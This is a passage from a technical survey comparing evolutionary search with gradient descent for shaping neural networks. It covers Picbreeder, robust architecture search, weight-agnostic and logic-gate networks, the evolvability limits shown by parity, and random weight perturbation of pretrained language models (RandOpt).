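| Warp | 0 | 9, none | 12, none |
| Butterfly | 0 | 25, none | 75, none |
| Skull | 0 | 23, none | 57, none |

Picbreeder users reached the skull in 74 generations, but the search with a fixed target never did. When it succeeded on the two easiest images, it built networks two to five times larger than the originals. Run length does not explain the extra size well. One run matched the simple pattern after 440 generations with 17 functions, and another took 9,320 generations and used 25.

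Woolley and Stanley blame the practice of scoring images by their resemblance to the target. The eye's early ancestors looked nothing like an eye, so a search scored this way would have discarded them. It instead keeps small patches that each improve part of the picture, and the patches accumulate. The scoring formula itself did work when the researchers supplied the right wiring for the simple pattern and evolved only its five weights, with 19 of 20 runs succeeding.

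This is strong evidence that removing gradients is not enough to produce a well-organised network. It does not show that removing the target is enough, because the experiment also replaced human judges, who tend to like symmetry, with a formula. Woolley and Stanley measured network size but did not vary individual weights, so their results show bloat, while fracture is a likely inference. Kumar and colleagues cite this experiment and say that the open-ended process may matter more than the choice between NEAT and gradient descent.

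### Better organisation with gradients

Gradient descent can produce more regular networks if the loss asks for regularity. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a November paper that shares two authors with Kumar and colleagues' study, add a second network called a unified factored organizer (UFO). In one version, the UFO takes a hidden unit's outputs over all pixels, compresses them to two numbers and tries to rebuild them. A symmetric or otherwise simple pattern survives the compression better than an irregular one. The main network minimises

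task loss + λ × rebuilding error,

where λ rises from zero early in training so that the network can begin to fit the picture first.

The program rescales every unit's outputs to the same mean and spread, so the main network can't reduce the error by shrinking them. The program also trains the UFO only on the parts of each pattern that it already rebuilds best, because otherwise the UFO could learn to rebuild irregular patterns and stop discouraging them.

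On the Picbreeder butterfly, this gave visibly more regular hidden units than ordinary training. Sheppard and colleagues also tested the UFO on a small language-model-style network that learned division modulo 97. Such networks often memorise their training examples long before they solve new ones. Adding the fastest version of the UFO to weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, cut the number of steps needed to solve new problems by a factor of about 12. This counts only the main network's steps, each of which also requires computation to train the UFO. The version that reads whole patterns is impractical for large problems because each pattern needs one number per input, or 65,536 for the butterfly.

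A network's wiring also affects its internal structure. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, gave it new weights and trained it by gradient descent. The trained network was partly organised, with many symmetric hidden units. They also started from a dense network and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others in the same layer, retraining after each round. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343 and became more regular. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not have this effect. The network's depth also had to suit the picture.

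Their score is the share of nonzero weights that can change slightly without making the picture unrecognisable, as judged by a vision-language model. The three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three test pictures. Because the score measures tolerance to change, it would also count weights that have no effect on the picture.

Two other follow-ups examine the search process. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reran Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of people. The models' images were less varied and less striking than the human ones, although giving the models different personalities increased visual variety. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) evolved image-drawing networks using a formula that rewards compositional structure. The resulting images had more unified features than those evolved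 with a reward for structure alone. Both studies assessed the images but not the networks that drew them, so neither shows whether an automated search can match the internal organisation of the network that draws the Picbreeder skull.

Search can also work directly on a network's internal signals, leaving gradient descent to train the weights. In *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, Vegesna and Dahal (2025) start with an untrained image classifier and, for each training image, evolve the outputs of one block of layers at a time, keeping those that lead to the right answer. They then use gradient descent to train a network to produce the evolved signals. The trained networks approached the accuracy of ordinary training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but developed differently during training. They needed three times as many layers per block as the network used in the search, and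 the experiments did not test whether the trained networks' representations were less fractured.

### Searching for robust architectures

Architecture search applies the search loop to a network's design, such as the operations in each layer and which layers feed into which. Gradient descent usually still trains the weights. This split makes sense because design choices are discrete, so the loss has no gradient with respect to them as it does for the weights.

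The ideal way to score a design for adversarial robustness is to train it adversarially from scratch, attack it and record the accuracy that remains. An attack with seven gradient steps makes each training step cost about eight times as much as usual, so few laboratories could afford this for a thousand designs. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, reduced the computation by sharing weights:

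1. They built one large network that contained every design under consideration as a part of itself.
2. At each training step, they picked one of these smaller networks at random and trained it on attacked images.
3. They sampled 1,000 designs, took their weights from the large network and tuned each briefly.
4. They attacked each tuned design and used its remaining accuracy as its score.

The best designs had more connections between layers than the worst ones. The researchers used this pattern to choose a family of networks called RobNet and trained them adversarially from scratch. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, the best RobNet kept 52.7% accuracy under a 20-step attack. With the same type of training, the standard ResNet-18 kept 45.6%, and the much larger WideResNet-28-10 kept 47.1%.

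A design may resist one attack and fail against others. *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks* (Liu and Jin, 2021) used five attacks and an evolutionary algorithm with Pareto ranking. To save time, the search scored each new design against one attack chosen at random and normalised the error rate so that designs facing different attacks could be compared. It then fully trained the designs on the Pareto front. These designs outperformed several widely used networks under attack, but a score from one random attack is noisy, so the search may have discarded some good designs.

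A network's design affects its robustness less than its training does. Without adversarial training, an ordinary network's accuracy under a strong attack at 8/255 is close to zero. Adversarial training accounts for roughly 45 of RobNet's 52.7 points and the design for about 7. Some of those 7 points may come from differences in how well the networks were trained. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, showed that stopping adversarial training at the right moment could match the gains of nearly all the newer training methods of the time.

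Design has a clearer effect on robustness when networks aren't trained for it. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked all 6,466 distinct networks in a standard collection, each trained in the same ordinary way. Among networks with equal numbers of weights, average accuracy across the attacks, some of them weak, ranged from 20% to 41%. None of these architecture studies scored networks with a verifier, so their results show resistance to known attacks, not certified accuracy.

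### Designs that work with almost any weight

Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, searched for network designs that perform well without training their weights. All connections in a candidate network share one weight. The search tests each candidate with six values of that weight, from −2 to 2, and averages the scores. It ranks candidates by their average score together with either their number of connections or their best single score, then makes new ones by adding units, adding connections or changing a unit's activation function.

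The next table compares the resulting networks with ordinary fixed designs on two simulated tasks. In one, a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it, and in the other, a car has to drive around a track. Higher scores are better.

| Weights | Pole: evolved, ordinary | Car: evolved, ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| One random value for all | 515, 7 | 375, −85 |
| Best single value for all | 723, 8 | 608, −37 |
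| A separate random value for each | 57, 21 | −69, −82 |
| Separately trained | 932, 918 | 893, 906 |

The wiring of the evolved designs encodes much of the solution. Training the weights still improves performance considerably, and after training, ordinary designs perform about as well as evolved ones. On MNIST, an evolved design classified about 92% of digits correctly when all its connections shared the best single weight, and 94% after training. A small convolutional network trained by gradient descent reaches about 99%.

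These networks tolerate a change that affects every weight equally, because selection tested them on that kind of change. When each weight varies independently, the weights lose their relations to one another and performance collapses, as the third row shows. A designer who wants robustness to independent noise has to include such noise in the fitness function, as an evolution strategy does.

### Binary weights and logic gates

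Networks built from discrete parts can be easier to verify exactly. In a binarised network, every weight and every hidden signal is either −1 or +1. Suppose a unit has weights +1, −1 and +1, and outputs +1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. The output is then +1 exactly when at least two of these three statements hold: the first input is +1, the second is −1, the third is +1. A program can translate the whole network into logical rules of this kind and give them to a SAT solver, which looks for inputs that satisfy a set of logical conditions.

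The problem is still NP-complete in general, but the translation needs no relaxation and avoids rounding errors. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, built a solver for these rules and trained networks to suit it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it checked binarised networks hundreds to thousands of times faster than exact verifiers checked ordinary networks with the same designs. In most cases it could verify a comparable share of images.

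Discrete weights don't require search, because gradient training can handle them by storing an ordinary number for each binary weight. The network uses only the number's sign when it runs. During backpropagation, the program treats the sign function as having a slope of 1 and updates the stored number. Hubara, Courbariaux and colleagues (2016) reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way in *Binarized Neural Networks*. Jia and Rinard also trained their networks by gradient descent and used the solver only to check them.

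A solver can choose a network's weights, but only for very small problems. *Training Binarized Neural Networks Using MIP and CP* (Toro Icarte, Illanes and colleagues, 2019) treated each weight as an unknown and required the network to classify every training example correctly. Every example adds constraints for every unit, so the experiments used at most 100 of the 60,000 available MNIST digits. With so little data, the solver-trained networks classified new digits better than gradient-trained ones did.

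Sarkar and colleagues used evolution strategies to train a small language model from random weights. The model ran entirely on integer arithmetic, but the search took far more computation than backpropagation did.

Logic-gate networks contain no weights after training. For very small ones, the fitness evaluation can also serve as a proof of correctness, because a finite set of tests can cover every input, as it can for Hillis's sorting networks. A circuit with four inputs has 16 input combinations, and the retina networks had 256. Each extra input doubles the number of cases, which rules out exhaustive testing for images.

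Gradient descent can train much larger circuits when the choice of gate is made gradual. During training, each unit is a weighted mixture of the 16 two-input gates, and each gate has a smooth formula. For inputs a and b between 0 and 1, AND becomes ab and OR becomes a + b − ab. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, these give 0.18 and 0.92, so an equal mixture of the two outputs 0.55. Backpropagation adjusts the weights, and after training each unit keeps only the gate with the largest weight. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) reached 86.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 61 million gates.

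Such a network is already a logical circuit, so it suits a SAT solver. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a SAT solver to check robustness and fairness on five datasets in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*. They too trained their circuits by gradient descent. So far, solvers have been more valuable for checking discrete networks of a useful size than for training them.

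## What happens when a property is rare in the population?

A search can select for a property only if some candidate already has it, or if the score shows which candidates are closer to having it. Otherwise every candidate scores the same, and the search has no basis for choosing between them. Engineers can divide the goal into stages, reward new behaviour or start from better networks, but each works only under certain conditions.

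### How many candidates a search needs

Let p be the base rate, the share of candidates that have the property before any selection. If a search draws N candidates independently, the chance that at least one of them has the property is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

For small p, a 95% chance takes about 3/p candidates.

| Base rate | Candidates for a 95% chance of a success | Chance that a population of 30 has none |
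|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 99.997% |

If a verifier takes one minute per candidate, three million candidates take 50,000 hours, or nearly six years of computation.

### When every score is the same

With a pass/fail score and a base rate of one in 1,000, an evolution strategy (ES) with a population of 30 gets no information from 97% of its rounds. In those rounds, every copy scores 0, so no score differs from the mean and the update is zero. Some versions of ES convert scores to ranks, as *Beyond the Best Guess* describes, but this doesn't help because tied copies either share a rank, which again gives no update, or get an arbitrary order, which moves the network at random.

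The first success comes after 34 rounds on average. The successful copy then has a normalised score of 5.4 and the other 29 have −0.19 each, so the network moves mainly in the direction of that copy's noise. Most of that noise probably had nothing to do with the success. ES then discards the copy, whereas a genetic algorithm would keep it as a parent.

Scoring each copy on many questions makes ties less likely. The smallest model that Qiu and colleagues tuned on the Countdown task solved only 0.1% of the problems at first. If each of 30 copies attempts 200 such problems, about six of the 6,000 answers will be correct, which is enough to separate some copies from the rest.

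Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, worked out how often ties occur in a version of ES that tests copies in pairs. It adds the same noise to one copy and subtracts it from the other, and a pair gives no information if both copies score the same. If q is the chance of a tie, all N pairs tie with probability qᴺ. They estimate q as

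q ≈ 1/√(4πBa(1 − a)(1 − ρ)),

where B is the number of questions, a is the model's accuracy before tuning, and ρ is the correlation between the two copies' correct answers.

For a model with 1.5 billion weights, 47% accuracy on GSM8K and 16 questions per round, the formula gives a 0.19 probability that a pair ties, which matches the measured rate. Two pairs both tie in 3.6% of rounds. Across 12 combinations of model and number of questions, five or fewer pairs were enough for a 95% chance of a usable difference. The formula can give a probability above 1 when accuracy is close to zero, so it is least reliable for rare properties.

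Cho and Han traced the collapse of training with two pairs to normalisation, since ties were too infrequent in these experiments to explain it. With only two pairs, normalising always produces one positive and one negative value of the same size, so a negligible difference moves the network as far as a large one. When they used the raw differences instead, the same model improved to about 55% on GSM8K. With this change, a model with half a billion weights stopped collapsing but did not improve, probably because it solved too few problems to begin with.

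The program can avoid almost all ties by measuring the probability that the model gives to the right answer, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. This probability changes slightly with almost any change in the weights. An earlier method, MeZO, used a score of this kind and needed only one pair per step. Qiu and colleagues note that it saved a lot of memory but was no more accurate than other methods. Since this score has a gradient, gradient-based training could use it too, so the reason to choose search would be savings like these.

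### Reaching a rare property in stages

If the score is graded, a search can raise its standard gradually. *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001) introduced a method of this kind to estimate rare engineering failures, such as damage to a building in an earthquake. Applied to a population of networks, it would work as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 random candidates and score them.
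2. Set a threshold that the best 100 reach.
3. Make small random changes to those 100, rejecting any change that falls below the threshold, until there are 1,000 candidates again.
4. Set a higher threshold that the best 100 of these reach, and repeat.

Each stage selects one candidate in ten, so after six stages the survivors represent one in a million of the original distribution. This takes about 6,000 evaluations instead of three million. The thresholds usually let through 10% to 30% of candidates, because a stricter threshold would make each stage a rare-event problem of its own and a looser one would require too many stages (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026, *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*).

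Multiplying the stage probabilities also gives an estimate of the base rate, which an engineer can use to judge whether a plain search could plausibly succeed. Estimating a rate of one in a million to within about 10% by ordinary sampling would take 100 million candidates, because the relative error is about 1/√(Np) for N candidates and a base rate of p.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applies the same procedure to inputs instead of weights, to search for rare failures within a single network. It estimates how often random inputs violate a property and produces examples of such inputs, even when they are too rare for ordinary sampling to find.

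Sampling in stages works only if the intermediate scores guide the samples toward the target. Kanjilal and Bect give a counterexample with two random numbers, a and b, each drawn from a standard bell curve. The target is any pair with a above 4 or b above 5. About 99% of the target's probability comes from pairs with a above 4, but the score improves quickly as b starts to rise and only slowly as a rises, until a passes 3.5. With 500 samples per stage, the samples typically all moved toward high b and missed the pairs with a above 4. The estimated probability was typically off by a factor of almost 80.

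Their solution divides the space into sectors and gives each its own threshold, so that early success in one sector does not eliminate the others. This reduced the typical error to a factor of about three, with only slightly more evaluations. However, protecting diversity helps only if the groups separate the important routes. When they drew the sectors differently, so that one contained all of the high-a region and half of the high-b region, the error was as large as before.

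An engineer can also make the task easier at first. Researchers evolving controllers to catch prey, for example, began with prey that stood still and then increased its speed. The resulting controllers were more efficient and more general than those evolved on the full task from the start. A search for adversarial robustness could likewise begin with a small radius and increase it, because every network that is robust within a large radius is also robust within a smaller one. The search would still fail if the networks that pass at the small radius were far from those that pass at the large one.

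### Novelty search

Sometimes a score is graded but misleading. A robot in a maze may have to move away from the goal before it can reach it, but a search that rewards closeness to the goal will favour robots that enter a dead end close to the goal. Researchers in evolutionary computation call such a score deceptive.

Novelty search chooses parents whose behaviour is unlike any it has recorded before, regardless of how close they come to the goal. In the maze, a robot's behaviour is the point where it stops. Its novelty is the average distance from that point to the nearest stopping points of other robots, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. The search checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to decide when to end the search.

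Researchers compared this rule with two others, using the NEAT algorithm to evolve the robots' networks. They ran each rule 40 times on each maze, for up to 250,000 evaluations.

| Rule for choosing parents | Runs that solved the easier maze | Runs that solved the harder maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Random choice | 21 | 4 |

On the harder maze, selecting for closeness did no better than choosing parents at random. On the easier maze it worked, but took 56,334 evaluations on average, compared with 18,274 for novelty search, and built networks with almost three times as many connections. The fixed targets in the Picbreeder experiment were probably deceptive in the same way.

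Novelty search succeeded partly because the maze limited what a robot could do. Once robots had stopped in all the easy places, reaching a new one meant learning to get around walls. When the researchers removed two outer walls, robots could find endless new stopping points in the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and selecting for closeness to the goal solved it in 2.

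Novelty search can work with a fairly crude description of behaviour. With the maze divided into just 16 squares, it still reached the goal, though it took about three times as many evaluations. But the designer has to choose a description in which new behaviour tends to lead to useful behaviour. This is much harder for an image classifier, which can give almost unlimited new combinations of wrong answers.

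### Making the property less rare

An engineer can also raise the base rate, p. If a better starting network raises p from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the chance that a population of 30 contains no success falls from 97% to 4%. This is one reason to start from a trained network, as Balauca and colleagues did. The benefit depends on how many useful changes lie near the starting weights, and a network trained for one property can be a poor starting point for another.

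The size of the mutations also affects p. When the one-weight network from earlier starts at w = −0.5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never produces a passing candidate, but noise with a standard deviation of 1 produces one 16% of the time. In a large network, noise that strong would usually destroy what the network had learned. The safe mutations described earlier allow larger steps without this damage, but they are less useful when the property requires behaviour very different from the parent's.

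A third option is to let each candidate learn before scoring it. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Hinton and Nowlan simulated networks with 20 possible connections. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible arrangements was any good, so a random one is right about once in a million tries. Each gene could fix a connection as present or absent, or leave it for learning to decide.

If a candidate's genes fix 10 connections correctly and leave 10 open, there are 1,024 ways to set the rest, and 1,000 random guesses find the right one about 62% of the time. With 15 fixed correctly, only 32 ways remain, and learning succeeds much sooner. The score can therefore reward a partly correct set of genes. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), a commentary on the experiment, describes this as giving value to a subset of genes that would otherwise be useless.

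This benefit requires extra computation. If 1,000 candidates each make 1,000 guesses, one generation takes a million tests, about as many as trying every arrangement. Learning is worthwhile when a guess takes much less computation than evaluating a new candidate, or when the candidate learns by a faster method than guessing.

### Which functions can evolve?

For some goals, no clever choice of mutations or population size makes an efficient search possible. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, proved this for a simple model of evolution. The model has n input bits, each −1 or +1, and an ideal function f that gives the best response to every input. A candidate r has the performance

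Perf(r) = average of f(x)r(x) over the inputs x.

Performance is 1 if r always agrees with f, 0 if it agrees half the time and −1 if it never does. A candidate with 85% accuracy therefore has a performance of 0.7.

In each generation, the search tests a limited number of mutations on a sample of inputs. If any mutations improve performance by at least a set margin, the search picks one of them at random. Otherwise, it picks one that leaves performance nearly unchanged. A class of functions is evolvable if this process reliably gets close to any function in the class from any starting point, with computation that grows only polynomially with n and the required accuracy. The designer may represent the candidates in any way, including as neural networks, and mutate them by any efficient method.

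Valiant proved that conjunctions without negation, such as "the first and fourth bits are both on", are evolvable when all inputs are equally likely. Parity functions are not evolvable under that condition. A parity function indicates whether an odd number of bits are on within a particular subset, and the search is not given the subset.

*Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) describes Vitaly Feldman's later proof that a class of functions is evolvable if and only if it can be learned from correlational statistical queries. A learner using these queries can only propose a function and receive an estimate of how well it agrees with the target on average, without seeing individual examples. A fitness score provides the same information.

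Feldman also showed that evolution cannot learn some much simpler functions if it has to work for every distribution of inputs. One example is the linear separator, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, as a single artificial neuron can. Under that requirement, evolution cannot guarantee even slightly better performance than chance on linear separators. As Valiant notes, linear programming can learn them from individual examples under any distribution, so the obstacle is the information lost when a search reduces all the examples to one score.

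### Why parity gives no partial credit

The difficulty already appears with three bits. The target is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. One candidate computes the parity of the first two bits, so it has found two of the three bits that matter. Another uses only the first bit.

| Input | Target | First two bits | First bit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
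| 011 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the first two bits are both 1 and cancel out. Each candidate matches the target on four of the eight inputs, which is no better than guessing. Adding the missing third bit to the first candidate would raise its accuracy from 50% to 100%, but its score does not show that it is one step away.

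A conjunction is much easier for a search to find, because every correct step improves the score. If the target is "all three bits are 1", a candidate that always answers 1 is right on one of the eight inputs. Checking the first bit raises this to five, checking the first two to seven, and checking all three to eight.

With 20 bits there are again 1,048,576 subsets, and a candidate that computes the parity of any wrong subset scores 50%. Staged thresholds can't help because there are no intermediate scores. Candidates that compute something other than a parity do little better. For any function with outputs of −1 and +1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to 1, so no such function can have a correlation of 0.01 or more with over 10,000 parities. With 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ parities. If the search can't detect correlations below 0.01, it needs more than 50 billion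 candidates for an even chance of detecting any signal.

Fidalgo and Ye (2025), in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, simulated the model on inputs of 5 to 50 bits. The search learned parity with five bits, but with ten or more its score stayed flat. Starting closer to the target made evolution faster on other functions but did not fix the failure on parity. The search learned conjunctions without negation in about one generation, though this probably overstates how easy they are. A conjunction of many bits is almost always false, so two long conjunctions agree on nearly every input even if they share no bits.

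Accepting mutations that leave the score unchanged also helped in the simulation. These mutations let a search drift across a flat region until it finds an improvement. On the majority function, which is true when at least half the bits are on, every run with up to 30 bits succeeded when Fidalgo and Ye accepted such mutations. When they accepted only improvements, every run with 20 or more bits failed.

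The theorem concerns how computation grows with n when the unknown parity is drawn from the whole class, so it doesn't rule out finding a small parity or one that the designer can partly guess. It also applies only when the search's sole information about a candidate is its average agreement with the target. Most safety properties probably allow more gradual improvement than parity does. For example, a classifier can go from being robust on 60% of images to 61%.

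Valiant suggests that evolution builds complicated functions through a series of simpler goals, each useful in its own right. Parity becomes easy this way. A designer could first reward the parity of two bits, then treat the result as a new input and reward its parity with a third, reaching 20 bits in 19 stages. But the designer would have to know which bits belong to the target, and finding those bits is the problem the search is supposed to solve.

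Gradient descent also struggles with parity. For a squared loss averaged over all inputs, the derivative with respect to a weight w depends on the target f only through the average of f(x) × ∂y/∂w, where y is the network's output. This average is also a correlation, and for a large parity it is almost always close to zero, so the gradient carries very little information about which bits matter. Optimisation is linked to statistical queries more generally, and *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) includes it among the applications of the statistical query model. Ordinary training uses small batches of individual examples, so the theorem does not strictly cover it, but large parities remain hard in practice. A program that treats each example as a linear equation can solve a 20-bit parity with little more than 20 examples. Parity therefore counts against relying on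 average scores and gives no reason to prefer gradients to search.

### Selective breeding and gradient descent

In a forum discussion of AI safety, one writer argues that training an AI model resembles selective breeding more than natural selection, because developers choose both the environment and the behaviour they reward. But the writer expects gradient descent to remove unwanted behaviour much more efficiently than breeding would. Someone breeding dogs that don't attack strangers has to wait for a suitable mutation or combination of genes, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in response to each training example.

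Another writer makes the same point about correcting mistakes. Developers who notice a harmful behaviour can add examples of it to the training data, whereas breeders might wait dozens of generations for mutations that reduce it. Those mutations could also have side effects or compete with other mutations the breeders want. A critic replied that repeating a crude process faster does not make it more precise, and that developers still cannot tell exactly which values they have instilled.

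Some of these disadvantages are specific to biology. Genes affect behaviour indirectly and a generation of dogs takes years, whereas an evolution strategy changes a network's weights directly and can finish a round in minutes or less. But in both cases, selection can only choose among variations that arise, while a gradient shows which change is needed.

In the one-weight network, a pass/fail search that starts from w = −0.5 with noise of 0.2 needs millions of candidates to find one that passes. Gradient descent on the hinge loss from the same point, with a step size of 0.1, raises w by 0.2 each time and passes after six steps. Part of this advantage comes from the graded loss, because an evolution strategy that used the hinge loss as its score would also make steady progress, though it would need several evaluations for each step.

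The test provides a gradient only because the hinge loss serves as a differentiable surrogate for passing it. Good surrogates are more common than they first appear, and examples include interval bounds and the penalties used to train safety certificates. Where nobody has found one, as with the verdict of a program that treats the network as a black box, gradient descent has no gradient to follow, but selection can still use any networks that pass.

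Reinforcement learning falls between the two. GRPO uses backpropagation, but it learns from the scores of answers that the model happens to produce. If one answer in 1,000 is correct and GRPO samples eight answers to a question, all eight are wrong 99.2% of the time. With a pass/fail score, GRPO then has no above-average answer to reinforce. Backpropagation can be used to make a sampled answer more likely, but it can't supply a correct answer that the model never sampled. To train a behaviour that almost never appears, developers have to provide examples of it, reward partial progress, or start with a model that produces it more often.

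## How common are useful changes near a pretrained model?

Weight changes that raise a task score are common enough near a large pretrained language model for random guessing to find them. They are much rarer near a small model, and guessing fails almost completely near an untrained one. The measurements so far cover task scores and simple behaviours, so they do not show how common robust or honest networks are.

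### Guessing as a test of a benchmark

Researchers once treated success by guessing as a sign that a problem was too easy. *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1996) showed that guessing weights at random solved several published test problems faster than the algorithms those problems had been used to promote.

In *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing* (1999), Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio repeatedly drew every weight of a small recurrent network at random between −100 and 100 until the network classified all the training sequences correctly. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward. In one problem, a single unit had to store which of two signals had started a long, noisy sequence. Guessing took 6 tries on average, compared with 1,600 for earlier methods. The problem had only three adjustable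 numbers, and getting their signs right was almost enough to solve it.

Guessing also found networks that could tell whether a sequence of more than 500 items contained an odd number of ones, after about 2,900 tries on average. This task is much easier than the parity problem in the previous section, where the search also had to find which bits counted. Here every item counts, so the network only has to flip one stored bit each time it reads a one. Adding noise to the inputs raised the average to 41,400 tries.

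Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio concluded that problems easily solved by guessing weights make poor benchmarks, because their solutions fill a large share of the weight space. They recommended guessing as a first check on new benchmarks, but wrote that they would never use it for a realistic task, which would need too many weights or too much precision.

### Solution density

*Neural Thickets* shows that guessing can work on a realistic task if the network is already well trained. Its main measure, solution density, is the probability that a random change to the weights raises a score by at least a margin m:

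δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

Here θ stands for the pretrained weights, s for the score and ε for the noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.001 for each weight. If a model scores 60% and 30 of 1,000 noisy copies score at least 65%, the density at a five-point margin is about 3%. The density is the base rate of noisy copies that beat the original's score by at least the margin m.

The researchers measured the density of useful changes around Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The density rose with model size at several margins, including five points. For a margin of zero, they tested 500 noisy copies of each model. The share that at least matched the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest on GSM8K, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown.

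The zero-margin figures overstate how many changes are useful. Scores depend partly on luck, so a change with no real effect would match or beat the original about half the time. The 64% figure therefore mainly shows that a large model tolerates these changes, which almost always harmed the smallest model. Luck is less likely to explain the rise at a five-point margin.

Changes that help with one task often hurt another. The researchers ranked 500 noisy copies on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry. They subtracted the average correlation between the tasks' rankings from 1, which gives 0 if the copies rank in the same order on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. This measure rose with model size, but chance variation in the scores also weakens correlations and may explain part of the rise. If the rankings were independent, only one copy in 1,000 would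 be in the top tenth on all three of any three chosen tasks. A search for several qualities may therefore need far more candidates than a search for one.

A small experiment suggests that useful changes depend on varied pretraining. Researchers trained a network to continue several kinds of curves, such as waves and straight lines, then made copies with small random changes to the weights. Given the start of a line, the copies continued it in many different ways, some of them close to correct. Without pretraining, small changes to the weights had almost no effect on the curve. A network pretrained only on lines already continued them almost perfectly, so there was little left to improve.

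### RandOpt

The paper turns this finding into a training method called RandOpt:

1. Draw 5,000 noise vectors at three noise levels and add each one to the pretrained weights.
2. Score all 5,000 noisy copies on 200 training examples.
3. Keep the 50 best copies.
4. Give each new question to all 50 and take their most common answer.

Unlike an evolution strategy (ES), RandOpt has no rounds of updates, so all the copies can run at once. With 200 processors and 2,000 copies, RandOpt took 3.2 minutes to reach 70% on Countdown with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model that started at about 65%.

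The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent. All the trained methods used the same amount of computation in training.

| Model | Original | PPO | GRPO | ES | RandOpt, 50 votes | ES, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 39.9 | 43.2 | 48.4 | 42.6 | 54.1 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 71.7 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
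| OLMo-3-7B, base | 78.5 | 82.8 | 78.2 | 89.1 | 85.0 | 86.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 86.7 | 87.5 |

RandOpt beat PPO and GRPO on every model and ES on five of the six, but those methods gave only one answer per question. When ES also took a vote over 50 answers, it beat RandOpt on all six.

Better formatting accounts for part of RandOpt's gain. The GSM8K checker marks a correct number wrong if it is not in the required place. With Qwen2.5-3B, RandOpt fixed the format on 19.0% of the test questions, where the original model had found the right number but presented it wrongly. On another 12.3%, RandOpt replaced a wrong number with the right one. The 12.3% includes any benefit from voting, so it does not show how much the individual copies improved at mathematics. GRPO's gain on the same test also came partly from formatting.

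Taking 50 votes also makes each answer require about 50 times as much computation. To avoid this, the researchers used ordinary gradient descent to train a single model on the group's answers. That model, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 74.9% on GSM8K, close to the group's 76.4%. The training added only about 2% to the computation, but the finished model no longer comes from guessing alone.

### Similar gains without changing the weights

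In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues obtained similar gains without changing the model's weights. At each step, a language model scores every possible next token, and here it picked the one with the highest score. For each "copy" of the model, the researchers drew one random number for each possible token and added it to that token's score, using the same numbers at every step and for every question. Each copy therefore consistently favored certain words, which could change its reasoning. The researchers then selected the best copies and took a vote among them, as RandOpt does.

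They compared this token noise with weight noise using the original RandOpt code, 5,000 copies and 50 votes. The two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Token noise did better on three and worse on three. These are the Countdown results in percent, together with a simple vote over 50 answers sampled from the unchanged model:

| Model | Original | Weight noise | Token noise | Vote without selection |
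|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.3 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.7 | 53.5 | 57.1 | 56.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |

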